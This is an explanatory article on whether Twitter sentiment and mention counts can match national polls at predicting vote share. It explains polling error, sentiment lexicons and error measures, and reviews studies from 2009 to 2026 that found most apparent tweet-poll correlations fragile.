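# Can Twitter Sentiment Match or Beat National Polls at Predicting Vote Share?

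## Polls, tweet scores and how forecast error is measured

Since around 2010, researchers have tried to predict how people will vote from what they write, like and share on social media. Most of this work has used Twitter, renamed X in 2023, because its posts were public and could be collected cheaply in bulk. Some forecasts named only a winner, while others predicted vote share, the percentage of the votes that a candidate or party receives. Opinion polls also estimate vote share, so people soon wondered whether tweets could replace polls. In a 2021 study of the 2020 US presidential election, the Twitter forecast was slightly less accurate than the national polls.

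The amount of data is a poor guide to a forecast's accuracy, partly because of how polls work, but Twitter's volume helps explain why people kept trying to predict elections with it. A typical national poll reaches one or two thousand people, while *Using Social Media To Predict the Future* (Phillips, Dowling and colleagues, 2017), a review of forecasting from social media, put Twitter traffic at more than 500 million posts a day in 2013.

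### How interviews become an estimate

A pollster draws a sample of people, ideally at random, asks them whom they support, and adjusts the answers so that the sample resembles the electorate. People drop out at every step. In July 2026, Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, invited 4,173 members of its standing panel of randomly selected adults to take a survey, and 3,554 (85 percent) did. When Pew also counted the people who had refused to join the panel or had left it, the response rate was 3 percent.

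The few people who answer polls differ from those who don't, and pollsters try to correct for this by weighting. If adults under 30 make up 10 percent of the interviews and 15 percent of the electorate, each of their answers counts one and a half times. Pollsters weight on age, sex, race and education together, usually by "raking", which adjusts the weights until the sample matches the population on each trait. Many now weight on politics too. *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Neal Rothschild, 2026) cites a Pew finding that nearly 70 percent of national polls in 2024 weighted on party or on respondents' past vote. Pollsters must also guess who will turn out, using a "likely-voter model" based on respondents' stated intentions and voting history. The result is a weighted percentage for each candidate, plus a remainder who are undecided or prefer someone else.

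The margin of error that newspapers print covers only the luck of the draw. If a fraction *p* of a simple random sample of *n* people backs a candidate, the 95 percent margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For an evenly split race, the formula gives a margin of error of 3.5 points with 800 respondents and 1.6 with Pew's 3,554. Pew reports 1.9 because weighting makes some answers count more than others, which reduces precision. The formula leaves out errors caused by people who never pick up the phone or by a wrong guess about turnout.

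*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, a 2018 paper by Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, compared 4,221 polls with the actual results of 608 state-level races for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. All the polls came from the last three weeks of a race. Their root mean square error, the square root of the average squared miss, was 3.5 points on a candidate's share of the two-party vote, about twice what most printed margins imply. Intervals that should have contained the result 95 percent of the time did so for 73 percent of Senate polls, 74 percent of governors' polls and 88 percent of presidential polls. Over the whole period, the errors averaged about zero, with no lasting tilt to either party. Within a single race, however, the polls tended to miss in the same direction, by about 2 points on average. The paper attributes this to pollsters struggling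 to reach the same people and screening for likely voters in similar ways.

This shared miss limits what a polling average can do. RealClearPolitics, the US site whose average researchers often use as a benchmark, takes a plain mean of recent polls. Other sites weight them: RacetotheWH's *2026 Senate Polling* page gives more weight to recent polls, large samples and pollsters with a good record. Suppose every poll in a race carries the same bias *b* plus independent noise with standard deviation σ. The mean of *k* polls then has an expected squared error of

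*b*² + σ²/*k*

If *b* is 2 points and the total error of a single poll is 3.5, σ is about 2.9. Averaging ten polls cuts the typical error from 3.5 points to about 2.2. Averaging a hundred cuts it to 2.0, and adding more polls barely reduces it further.

In the comments under *Survey Statistics* (2026), a statistics blog post about this paper, a reader objected to "twice the stated margin" as a general rule because bias does not shrink as the sample grows, and very large samples of volunteers often do worse than small, carefully drawn ones. One of the paper's authors agreed that the factor of two was only a convenient summary. The reader's point also applies to a collection of tweets, which is a very large sample of volunteers.

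### Turning tweets into a share

Tweets aren't answers to a poll question, so researchers have to decide what counts as support. The crudest measure is the tweet count, the number of tweets that mention a candidate. A candidate's predicted vote share is their tweet count divided by the total for all candidates. Because this method ignores what the tweets say, an insult counts as much as an endorsement, and a scandal can look like a surge in support.

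A sentiment score is a number for how positive or negative a text is. Many researchers get theirs from a lexicon, a list of words with a value for each. VADER, which C. J. Hutto and Eric Gilbert designed for social media and published in 2014, is a common choice. Human raters rated each entry between −4 and +4. For example, "great" has a value of 3.1, "good" 1.9 and "horrible" −2.5. The program adds up the values in a post, adjusts for things like negation and capital letters, and converts the sum *S* to a score between −1 and 1 with the formula *S*/√(*S*² + 15).

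In the made-up post "Great speech by Biden tonight", only "great" is on the list, so *S* is 3.1 and the score is 0.62. An exclamation mark would raise the score to 0.66, and "not great" would lower it to −0.51. By convention, a score of 0.05 or more is positive, so the post is correctly classified as positive about Biden.

The post "What they are doing to Trump is horrible" scores −0.54, which counts as negative about Trump, although its writer almost certainly supports him. The score measures tone, but a vote forecast needs stance, which is whether a post supports or opposes a candidate. Sarcasm causes the opposite error, since a sarcastic "Great job, Joe" scores as praise.

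A trained classifier, the alternative to a lexicon, is a model that learns from posts people have already labelled, so it can pick up phrases that a lexicon doesn't list. If the labels record tone, however, it still scores the post about Trump as negative. A stance classifier needs labels that record support for or opposition to a named candidate. These take more work, because the labeller has to know who "they" are and what they are doing to Trump.

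Even with perfect labels, the researcher still has to convert them into a share, and the choice can matter more than the scoring. Some invented figures show how much:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that mention the candidate | 600,000 | 400,000 |
| Positive posts | 180,000 | 200,000 |
| Negative posts | 240,000 | 80,000 |

A has 60 percent of the tweets but 47 percent of the positive ones (180,000 of 380,000). If a negative post about one candidate counts as support for the other, A has 37 percent (260,000 of 700,000). All three measures are defensible, and a researcher who already knows the election result can pick the one that comes closest to it.

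Structural features, such as likes, retweets and followers, measure reaction and reach without using the text of tweets. They have no natural conversion into votes, since five million followers may reflect fame, years in office or automated accounts. Researchers usually use a regression, in which the predicted share is a constant plus a coefficient times likes, another times retweets, and so on. They choose the coefficients that best reproduce known vote shares or poll numbers. Fitting the model therefore requires polls or past results, and with few of them it can fit chance patterns.

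However posts are converted into a forecast, they are less independent than poll interviews, so ten thousand retweets of one joke about a candidate should not be counted as ten thousand separate opinions. Phillips and colleagues compare social media users to a network of sensors, but ordinary sensors do not influence each other. After the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, users on Reddit and other platforms repeated one another's suspicions until they settled on the wrong man.

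Phillips and colleagues also distinguish between what users know and what they guess. One group used posts to work out when football matches would take place, to within eight hours and up to six days ahead, since players, journalists and fans all knew the date. Another tried to predict the winners of matches at the 2014 World Cup and did no better than chance on the early ones. Elections fall in between, because users know how they mean to vote but have no special knowledge of how everyone else will.

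### Measuring the miss

The most common score in this literature is mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap in percentage points between predicted and actual shares, ignoring sign:

MAE = (1/*n*) × Σ |predicted − actual|

where *n* is the number of candidates or parties. The final RealClearPolitics average in 2020 had Joe Biden on 51.2 percent and Donald Trump on 44.0. CFR's *The 2020 Election by the Numbers* (2020), from the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the result as 51.3 and 46.8. The average missed Biden's share by 0.1 points and Trump's by 2.8, so its MAE was 1.45, or roughly "1.5 points off".

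Pollsters and journalists more often talk about the margin, meaning the leader's share minus the runner-up's. RealClearPolling's own *2024 National* page puts its final 2020 average at Biden +7.2 and the result at Biden +4.5. That is an error of 2.7 points, nearly twice the 1.45 calculated from the same polls on the same day.

When a forecast has one candidate too high and the other too low, the error on the margin is twice the MAE, because the margin error adds the two misses and MAE averages them. Kellner (2026), in *Where America's pollsters got the mid-terms wrong*, does this conversion for last month's congressional elections, where a 5-point miss on the Democrats' lead meant a miss of about 2.5 points on each party's share. In 2020 the margin error was slightly less than twice the MAE because the polling average had both Trump and Biden too low, though Biden only very slightly.

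Undecided voters also complicate the comparison. In the 2020 polling average, 4.8 percent of respondents were "other" or "undecided", but only 1.9 percent of voters chose anyone other than Biden or Trump, so some of Trump's shortfall in the polls came from undecided voters. Many researchers avoid this problem by dividing each candidate's share by the two-party total. On that basis, the average had Biden at 53.8 percent against an actual 52.3, an error of 1.5 points for each candidate and 3.0 points on the margin.

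A tweet model with an MAE of 2 points looks better than the 2020 polls when compared with 2.7 and worse when compared with 1.45, but only the comparison with 1.45 is like for like. The number of parties also matters. In a country with ten parties, six of them on 1 or 2 percent, the small parties lower the MAE regardless of how well the method predicts the large ones.

R-squared is the other frequent score. It compares the squared errors of a forecast with those of someone who predicts the mean every time:

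R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − mean)²

A value of 1 is a perfect forecast, and 0 is no better than the mean. Many papers instead report the R-squared of a line fitted to the data afterwards, which can make a forecast look much better than it is. With two candidates, the line passes through both points, so R-squared is 1 even if the tweets are noise. R-squared is also 1 for a forecast that puts every party 10 points too high. In a multi-party system, any measure that separates the big parties from the tiny ones will score well, even if it uses only last year's news. It is much harder to make a poor forecast look good with an MAE in points.

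### How accurate polls have been

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for pollsters, reviews the polls after each presidential election. It measures the error on the margin in two ways. Absolute error is the size of the miss, and signed error also includes its direction. If one poll overstates a candidate's margin by 10 points and another understates it by 10 points, their average absolute error is 10 points and their average signed error is zero.

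*Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling* (Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues, 2022) covers 2,858 public polls and concentrates on the last two weeks of the campaign. The 66 national polls from those weeks missed the margin by 4.5 points on average, the worst figure in 40 years. The average signed error was close to that, at 3.9 points in Biden's favour, because nearly all the misses went the same way. The task force ruled out several popular explanations, including late deciders and respondents who hid their support for Trump. It thought people who refused polls probably voted differently from people who took them, but could not prove it because nobody knows how the refusers voted.

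The next review, AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025), reported smaller errors. National presidential polls missed by 2.6 points on average. Across 611 polls for all offices, the average miss was 3.3 points, down from 5.3 in 2020 and 5.2 in 2016. But the polls underestimated Republicans for the third presidential election in a row.

| Election | Average miss of national presidential polls, on the margin |
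|---|---|
| 2000 | 2.8 points |
| 2004 | 2.1 |
| 2008 | 1.8 |
| 2012 | 2.9 |
| 2016 | 2.2 |
| 2020 | 4.5 |
| 2024 (two-party margin) | 2.6 |

Halving these figures gives a rough error per candidate of 1 to 1.5 points in most years and a little over 2 in 2020. These are errors for the average single poll. A polling average usually does better, as the RealClearPolitics average did in 2020, when it missed the margin by 2.7 points.

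In the November 2026 midterms the polls erred in the opposite direction. Pew's analysis, *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026), concluded that they got the direction of the election right but generally understated the Democrats' advantage. In its first version, of 6 November, Democratic candidates beat their polling averages by about 4 points on the margin across 27 races for senator and governor, and by at least 2 points in 23 of them, according to *Early 2026 election analysis finds polls understated Democratic margins* (2026), a report on the news site FingerLakes1.com. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) used a wider set of races and found a miss of 3.5 points, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 since 1998. In the national vote for the House of Representatives, the polls had the Democrats ahead by about 9 points, and the party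 was heading for a lead of about 14. The RealClearPolitics average had the wrong leader in the races for Texas governor and a South Carolina Senate seat, according to *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026). All these comparisons rest on unofficial counts.

Morris blames the likely-voter models. In the September and October surveys that Morris helps run, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the result, so the samples seem to have included the right people. Morris has a stake in that conclusion, and Pew called it too early to settle the cause. Rothschild says pollsters' corrections for missing Trump voters may have helped produce the new error. Shifting the 2026 polls towards the Republicans because of the errors in 2020 and 2024 would have made them less accurate. A model that learns its correction from past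 polling errors can go wrong in the same way.

### Simpler forecasts to beat

A baseline is a simple rival forecast that a method must beat to be useful, and polls are the hardest baseline to beat. If a tweet model regularly beat the polling average over many races, the tweets would have to contain information that pollsters miss. Simpler baselines can rule out weaker methods, and some are surprisingly accurate.

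One baseline is the previous election's result. In 2016 Hillary Clinton won 48.2 percent of the popular vote and Trump 46.1, a lead of 2.1 points. A forecaster who copied those figures for 2020 would have missed the Democratic and Republican shares by 3.1 and 0.7 points, an MAE of 1.9, somewhat worse than the polls' 1.45. The copied figures would have been closer on the margin, missing by 2.4 points against the polls' 2.7. US presidential elections have lately been so stable that a forecaster with no data about the current campaign can achieve an error of 2 points per candidate. A method should at least beat the last result, which would show that it has detected some change since then.

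Another simple baseline is to predict that the incumbent will win. For presidents, this was right in 2004 and 2012 and wrong in 2020. It predicts a winner but not a vote share, so it is a baseline for studies that report how many races they called correctly. In the US House, usually more than nine in ten members who run again win, so a method that calls 85 percent of those races correctly does worse than this baseline. In a single two-candidate race, a coin flip would pick the winner half the time.

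Several researchers have trained models on Twitter data to predict the next day's polling average. The persistence forecast, which predicts that tomorrow's value will equal today's, is an important baseline for these models. An average of ten polls changes little overnight. If a new poll replaces one that differs from it by 3 points, the average shifts by 0.3. A model can therefore come within a few tenths of a point of tomorrow's average by repeating today's, and only an error smaller than the persistence forecast's is evidence that the tweets improved the prediction.

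## Studies that compare tweets with poll trends

A polling average barely changes overnight, but it can move several points over several months. Some researchers have therefore tested whether a daily Twitter score rises and falls with the polls, rather than whether it matches the election result. They usually measure this with the correlation coefficient, *r*, which is 1 when two series move in exact proportion, 0 when they have no straight-line relationship, and −1 when one falls in proportion as the other rises.

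### The first comparison, 2008–2009

In *From Tweets to Polls*, O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2010) compared a billion tweets from 2008 and 2009 with US telephone polls on consumer confidence, Barack Obama's job approval in 2009, and the 2008 presidential race between Obama and John McCain. Consumer confidence, which Gallup measured daily and the University of Michigan monthly, is how optimistic people feel about the economy and their own finances.

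For each subject they kept the tweets that contained a keyword, such as "jobs" or "obama", which was usually less than half a percent of a day's tweets. They then looked for words from a lexicon of about 1,600 positive and 1,200 negative words. A tweet with any positive word counted as positive and a tweet with any negative word as negative, so some tweets counted as both. The score for day *t* was

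*x*ₜ = (positive tweets on the topic) / (negative tweets on the topic)

With 300 positive and 150 negative tweets, the score is 2. The method misclassified many tweets. The lexicon lists "will" as positive because of the noun, as in "strong will", so the program also counted the verb as positive in thousands of tweets. O'Connor and colleagues argued that such errors mostly cancel out over many tweets. That holds if the errors stay about the same from day to day, but not if the mix of users or their language changes, and Twitter's traffic grew fiftyfold in those two years.

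The daily score jumped about much more than the polls did, so they smoothed it by averaging each day with the *k* − 1 days before it. They also shifted the series by a lag of *L* days, to test whether tweets moved before the polls:

poll on day *t* + *L* = *b* + *a* × (average score over the *k* days ending on day *t*) + error

The constants *a* and *b* convert the tweet score into the units of the poll. The researcher chooses *k* and *L*.

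The score for "jobs" had a correlation of 0.73 with Gallup's consumer confidence with 15 days of smoothing and no lag, and 0.79 with 30 days of smoothing and the best lag. The correlation with the Michigan index reached 0.64 when the tweets came 50 days before the survey. For Obama's job approval, the correlation was 0.73. O'Connor and colleagues concluded that cheap text data could supplement or even replace polls.

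Other results from the same data were less encouraging. The scores for "job" and "economy" had correlations of only 0.10 and 0.07 with Gallup's index. In the 2008 election polls, the "obama" score had a correlation of −0.08 with Obama's support. The number of tweets about Obama had a much higher correlation with his support, at 0.79, but the number of tweets about McCain also rose with Obama's support, at 0.74. O'Connor and colleagues suggested that both counts went up when there was more election news, most of which was good for Obama that year.

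They also tested how well tweets could forecast Gallup's index 30 days ahead, using only earlier data to fit the model. The tweet-based forecasts had a correlation of 0.775 with the later polls. Forecasts from the index's own past values reached 0.804, and adding the tweets raised this only to 0.810.

### Why smoothed series correlate so easily

Two series that both trend upwards will correlate even if they have nothing to do with each other. Suppose that a straight-line trend accounts for a fraction *T*₁ of the variation in one series and *T*₂ of the variation in the other, and that the remaining ups and downs are unrelated. If both trends go the same way, the correlation is about

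*r* = √(*T*₁ × *T*₂)

Smoothing raises the correlation between tweets and polls. Suppose a slow trend accounts for 20 percent of the variation in a noisy tweet score and 80 percent of the variation in a steadier poll series. Their correlation is 0.40. A 15-day average cuts the variance of random daily noise to a fifteenth and leaves the trend almost intact, so the trend now accounts for 79 percent of the variation in the tweet score, and the correlation rises to 0.79. The same rise would occur if the tweets had the same trend but were unrelated to the election.

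Obama's approval rating fell for most of 2009, as new presidents' ratings often do, so any score that drifted down that year would have correlated with it. Consumer confidence had one large dip, falling through 2008 and recovering in 2009. If the tweet score also has a dip, a researcher can usually line the two up by shifting the score several weeks.

The number of days overstates the amount of independent data. Two years contain 730 daily values, but consecutive 30-day averages share 29 of their 30 days, and only 24 such averages fit into two years without overlapping. Significance tests that treat the days as independent will therefore produce far too many false positives.

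### Retesting the "jobs" tweets

The best-known 2010 result was the link between tweets and consumer confidence, which Conrad, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues (2019) tried to recover in *Social Media as an Alternative to Surveys of Opinions About the Economy*. Some of them had earlier found that the link held until 2011 and then disappeared. The team suspected that advertisements and off-topic posts had hidden it. They took a random sample of 500 "jobs" tweets a day from 2008 to mid-2014 and compared them with daily answers to the Michigan survey.

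With the original settings and years, they got a correlation of 0.65, nearly the same as the 0.64 from 2010. They then sorted the tweets by content. The correlation was 0.17 for tweets about news and politics, which should have reflected opinions about the economy best, and −0.23 for tweets about people's own jobs. It was 0.71 for job advertisements and 0.42 for irrelevant tweets, many of them about Steve Jobs.

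Advertisements could in principle follow consumer confidence, because companies hire more in good times. But their correlation went from 0.71 to 0.32 or −0.24 when the researchers changed the scoring formula, so Conrad and colleagues thought this unlikely. The result for all "jobs" tweets was just as fragile:

| Daily score | Correlation with the Michigan index, 2008–2009 |
|---|---|
| Positive ÷ negative | 0.65 |
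| Positive ÷ (positive + negative) | 0.48 |
| (Positive − negative) ÷ all tweets | 0.00 |

The first two formulas rank days in the same order but treat extreme days differently. Under the first, a ratio of 10 to 1 counts five times as much as a ratio of 2 to 1, while the second scores them 0.91 and 0.67. Part of the original correlation must therefore have come from the size of the spikes. The third formula also depends on how many tweets contain any word from the lexicon. Nobody had a reason in advance to prefer one formula to another.

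The correlation also depended on which program scored the tweets. It was 0.54 with VADER and 0.18 with TextBlob, another common tool. Conrad and colleagues tried every smoothing window up to 100 days and every lag up to 100 days in either direction. The correlation was highest with the longest windows and with tweets about 100 days ahead of the survey. They could think of no reason why Twitter users would be more than three months ahead of everyone else.

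They also tried a measure that trends affect less, called comovement, which is the share of periods in which both series move in the same direction. Unrelated series should score about 0.5. The "jobs" tweets scored 0.47 from day to day and 0.52 from week to week. The monthly score was 0.70 if each month began on the 1st but 0.61 if it began on the 2nd. Two years contain only 23 month-to-month changes, so those scores mean 16 and 14 matches, and a fair coin comes up heads at least 16 times in 23 about 5 percent of the time. The daily score is weak evidence either way because the Michigan survey interviews about 500 people a month, or some 17 a day, so its daily changes are mostly noise and would hide a real link.

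The results for separate years are harder to explain away. With the 2010 settings, the correlations were:

| 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 (to June) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.66 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.41 |

The numbers went up and down from the start, whereas a gradual increase in advertisements or a gradual change in writing style on Twitter should have made them decline gradually. Conrad and colleagues concluded that the original relationship was probably a coincidence, and that the same was true of their own earlier work extending it.

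Cody, Reagan and colleagues (2016) had reached the opposite conclusion in *Public Opinion Polling with Twitter*, using a different lexicon and tweets from 2008 to 2015. They found that the tone of tweets containing "job" followed the Michigan index better after 2011, the period in which Conrad and colleagues' "jobs" tweets failed. Yet "job" had shown almost no relationship with Gallup's index in 2010. A real connection between tweets and the economy should not depend this much on whether the keyword is "job" or "jobs".

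### Placebo words

Opinions about politicians may be easier to read from tweets than opinions about the economy, since users often make clear whom they support. Ferg, Conrad and Gagnon-Bartsch (2021), in *A Critical Evaluation of Tracking Public Opinion with Social Media*, therefore chose presidential approval as a best case. They collected 1,000 tweets a day containing "Trump" from his inauguration in January 2017 to August 2019, scored their sentiment with VADER, and compared the scores with FiveThirtyEight's approval average. They tried every smoothing window from 1 to 45 days and every lag from 30 days behind the polls to 30 days ahead. The best of these 2,745 combinations had a correlation of 0.516.

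To find out whether 0.516 was high, they repeated the search with placebos, which were words and symbols with no connection to presidential approval. They used 497 ordinary ones that appeared every day in a separate random sample of 5,000 tweets a day, and found the best combination of window and lag for each. Twenty-three of them, including "walk", "piece", "room", "enough" and "17", had a stronger correlation with Trump's approval than the word "Trump" did, ignoring sign.

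That is 4.6 percent, which would narrowly pass the usual 5 percent significance test. But the figure depended on the end date of the data, and from mid-2018 onwards it was mostly between 5 and 10 percent. The comparison was also probably biased in favor of "Trump", because many placebo words had fewer than 1,000 tweets a day and therefore noisier scores. Ferg and colleagues accepted that there might be a weak signal, but not a useful one.

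The best settings for "Trump" were 45 days of smoothing and tweets 30 days behind the polls, both at the edge of the permitted range. Many of the placebo words also did best with the longest smoothing window. If tweets followed approval at a fixed delay, the correlation should peak near that delay and fall on both sides.

Other researchers have found that tweets move before polls. Cody and colleagues reported that the tone of "Obama" tweets matched his approval ratings better when the tweets came three months before the polls. *Predicting Changes In Public Opinion With Twitter*, an American University dissertation, found that changes in sentiment about the president predicted changes in approval 14 days later. Studying changes is a better design because it removes most of a steady trend. Still, leads of three months and two weeks and a delay of one month are hard to reconcile as estimates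 of the same thing, even allowing for different presidents.

Ferg and colleagues also describe a 2014 Dutch study by Daas and Puts, in which messages containing the Dutch words for "the" and "a" followed consumer confidence as closely as messages about the economy did. Without this placebo test, the economic messages would have looked like a good measure of consumer confidence.

Two recent studies of X use similar checks but don't compare posts with polls. *Sympathy over Polarization (2025)* measures how posts about Trump changed after the attempt to assassinate him on 13 July 2024. A test that used 11 July as a false date for the shooting still found a significant but smaller rise in favourable posts, because attitudes on the platform were already improving. *Shifting Narratives (2025)* compares news coverage of homelessness with sentiment on X using a Granger test, which checks whether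 past values of one series help predict another. The results were statistically significant in every state studied, but the correlations were weak. These studies show only that trends and significance tests remain a problem with newer data.

### Attention and support

Even a correlation that survived a placebo test would not show what the tweets were measuring. Jungherr, Schoen and colleagues (2017), in *Digital Trace Data in the Study of Public Opinion*, argue that mentions on Twitter measure attention to politics. Attention and support sometimes go together, for example when a popular candidate dominates the news, but a scandal brings a party attention and costs it votes. Researchers who check only whether tweets correlate with polls cannot tell whether the tweets measure attention or support, and Jungherr and colleagues criticise earlier work for never testing attention as a rival explanation.

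One study of the 2013 German federal election used about 1.4 million politically relevant tweets by 98,000 users between 1 July and election day, 22 September. For each of eight parties, it calculated a daily share of mentions, by keyword and by hashtag, and a share of hashtags such as "#cdu+", which German users add to show approval of a party. It compared these shares with published polls on the same day, a day earlier and a day later.

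They found no consistent relationship between hashtag share and poll support. Same-day correlations ran from −0.29 for the Greens to 0.32 for the AfD, a new party critical of the euro. Hashtag share was also far more volatile than poll support. For the Pirate Party, its variance was 33, compared with 0.3 for the polls. The Greens are the clearest case because their poll support did change. It fell by about 4.5 points over the twelve weeks, according to the fitted trend, while their share of hashtags rose by nearly 3.

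Mentions jumped when politics was in the news. Those of the two biggest parties peaked on 1 September, the day of the televised debate between their leaders. The liberal FDP normally had about 430 keyword mentions a day but reached as many as 18,465. Its hashtags spiked on 15 September, when it unexpectedly lost all its seats in Bavaria's state parliament, and stayed high for the next week as people wondered whether the same would happen nationally. A forecaster who read those mentions as support would have expected the FDP to gain votes when it was in serious trouble.

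The number of times parties were mentioned also matched their vote shares poorly. The Pirates, whose supporters were unusually active online, had 29 percent of the hashtags but 2.2 percent of the vote. Counting only positive tweets did not help, whether the researchers classified them by hand, by a statistical method or by the "+" hashtags.

Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that this was a hard case. Few Germans used Twitter, the campaign was uneventful, and most parties' poll numbers hardly moved. When polls barely change, most of their day-to-day variation is sampling error, which no other series can track, so the weak daily correlations would prove little by themselves. The evidence that tweets reflect attention comes more from the Greens' opposite trends and the dates of the spikes, and the 2008 McCain result also fits.

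### Clinton and Trump in 2016

The best evidence on the other side comes from Bovet, Morone and Makse (2018), in *Validation of Twitter opinion trends with national polling aggregates*. They agreed that mentions measure attention and that positive words are a poor guide to support, so they classified users by stance. They analyzed 171 million tweets about Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump, sent by 11 million users between 1 June and election day, 8 November 2016.

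They began with four hashtags whose meaning was clear, #MAGA, #ImWithHer, #NeverTrump and #NeverHillary, and looked for others that often appeared in the same tweets. The hashtags separated into two clusters, one for Trump or against Clinton and one for Clinton or against Trump. Tweets with these hashtags gave them about a million labelled examples without manual labelling. They trained a classifier on these examples and applied it to the remaining tweets. Each day, they counted each user as a supporter of whichever candidate most of that user's tweets favoured, so people who tweeted more often had no extra weight.

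Clinton had more supporters on Twitter, but Trump's tweeted more. She averaged 55 percent of each day's users to Trump's 40, while his supporters tweeted 3.9 times a day on average and hers 2.6 times. In total, 9.6 million tweets had only pro-Trump or anti-Clinton hashtags, and 3.0 million had only pro-Clinton or anti-Trump ones. In an earlier preprint, Bovet and colleagues compared their measure with counts of users who mentioned each candidate, the same counts adjusted for sentiment, and a measure based on the four original hashtags. These three alternatives mostly put Clinton below 50 percent when she was ahead in the polls.

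Bovet and colleagues compared their Twitter series with the *New York Times* average of 270 national polls, after removing undecided voters and minor candidates. With 13 days of smoothing, the correlation was 0.93 and the typical gap between them was 0.31 points. The tweets were ahead of the polls by 10 days. Part of that lead must come from the polling average itself, since pollsters take days to interview people and publish, and an average contains older polls.

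These figures come from choosing the constants and the lag using data from the whole campaign, so the warnings about smoothed series apply. But the study also includes an out-of-sample test, in which the model was fitted on data from June, July and August, then used with tweets to estimate the polling average seven days ahead until election day. The correlation was 0.89. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation found afterwards, because a coincidence over the summer would probably not have continued into the autumn.

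| Method for estimating the polls 7 days ahead | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| Straight line through the last three weeks of polls | 1.19 points |
| Average of the polls from June to August | 0.83 |
| Twitter | 0.40 |
| ARIMA model of the polls | 0.33 |

ARIMA is a standard time-series method that predicts a series from its own recent values and forecasting errors. It did slightly better than Twitter, as the poll's own history had in the 2010 study. The comparison slightly favors ARIMA, which received new polls until the end, while the Twitter model received none after 1 September. Bovet and colleagues take the small gap as support for their method, but a forecaster who had the new polls would have done better with ARIMA than with the tweets.

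Changes in their series also do not necessarily mean that people changed their minds. The number of Clinton supporters who tweeted varied about twice as much from day to day as the number of Trump supporters, and this explains most of the movement in the two candidates' shares. On 28 October, when the FBI director told Congress about new emails that might concern Clinton, Trump's share rose mainly because fewer Clinton supporters tweeted. The series therefore partly measures enthusiasm, even though it is built on stance. In the preprint, Bovet and colleagues suggest that polls may have a similar problem, which would help to explain why the series and the polls agree.

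### From poll trends to vote share

Like the R-squared of a fitted line, a correlation ignores the level of support, so a tweet score can follow the polls perfectly and still be far from any plausible vote share. To turn the one into the other, Bovet and colleagues fitted this formula to the polls:

Clinton's poll share = 0.185 × (her share of Twitter supporters 10 days earlier) + 0.415

The formula converts a 10-point rise on Twitter into a 1.85-point rise in the polls. It would put Clinton at 60 percent if every user supported her and at 41.5 percent if none did, so most of the estimate comes from the constant, which comes from the polls. Without the formula, the daily average of 55 to 40 gives Clinton 57.9 percent of the two-party vote, nearly 7 points more than the 51.1 percent she won. Counting each user once over the whole campaign gives 64 percent to 28, which makes her two-party share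 more than 18 points too high. Bovet and colleagues say that Twitter cannot give the exact percentage of supporters in the population.

Fitting tweets to polls in this way also reproduces the polls' errors. In 2020, a Twitter series that perfectly matched the final RealClearPolitics average would have underestimated Trump by as much as the average did. In theory, a ten-day lead over the polls might reduce the error by picking up late changes that had not yet reached the average. But Bovet and colleagues measured their accuracy against later polls, and only a comparison with the votes could show whether the lead improves predictions of vote share.

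## Predictions of a single result from tweets alone

Bovet and colleagues needed polls to convert their Twitter series into vote shares. Other researchers have tried to estimate each party's share from one campaign's tweets, without polls, and compared the estimates with the result. Nearly all of them did this after the election, when they already knew the result.

### The German election of 2009

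Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues reported the best-known success in *Predicting Elections with Twitter* (2010). They collected 104,003 tweets posted between 13 August and 19 September 2009, ahead of Germany's election on 27 September. Each tweet named one of the six parties in the German parliament or a prominent politician from one of them. About 70,000 of the tweets named a party, and the researchers used each party's share of these mentions as the forecast of its vote share. A tweet that named two parties counted once for each.

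| Party | Share of mentions | Share of the six-party vote | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU (conservatives) | 30.1% | 29.0% | 1.0 |
| SPD (social democrats) | 26.6% | 24.5% | 2.2 |
| FDP (liberals) | 17.3% | 15.5% | 1.7 |
| Die Linke (socialists) | 12.4% | 12.7% | 0.3 |
| Greens | 8.0% | 11.4% | 3.3 |
| CSU (the CDU's Bavarian sister party) | 5.6% | 6.9% | 1.3 |

The tweet count had an MAE of 1.65 points and put the parties in the right order. *Election Forecasts with Twitter* (Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues, 2010), a longer version of the study, reports errors of 1.1 to 1.7 points for six polling institutes. The tweet count was therefore about as accurate as the worst poll, and it cost almost nothing.

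It is not obvious why this should work. One of the team's randomly chosen example tweets read "Only a matter of time until the SPD dissolves", and it counted in the SPD's favour. Also, just 84 of the 14,056 users wrote 21 percent of the messages, and accounts with "SPD" or "CDU" in their names gave about 80 percent of their mentions to their own party.

Tumasjan and colleagues compared Twitter to a financial market, where a small, unrepresentative group of traders can still arrive at an accurate price. They did not claim that these Twitter users resembled the electorate. Users read one another's posts, retweet the valuable ones and follow reliable accounts, so individual biases could cancel out. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had objected that blogs have no prices and give writers no financial reason to be accurate. The team answered that prediction markets with play money forecast as well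 as those with real money, so the prospect of a good reputation may be enough of an incentive.

But counting tweets doesn't reward accuracy the way even a play-money market does. A trader who bets on a party with no chance loses the stake, while a user who tweets about that party fifty times adds fifty to its count.

Germany had such a party in 2009, the Pirate Party, which campaigned on internet freedom and had an enthusiastic following online. Tumasjan's team left it out because it had no seats in parliament. Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2011), in *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*, repeated the analysis with tweets they had collected themselves during the campaign. They found 178,825 mentions of the original six parties in the same five weeks, against 102,666 in the original study. With those parties and dates their MAE was 1.51 points, so the first result did not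 depend on one team's data collection. When they included the Pirates, the MAE rose to more than 9 points, because the party had 34.8 percent of the mentions, more than any other, but 2.1 percent of the vote.

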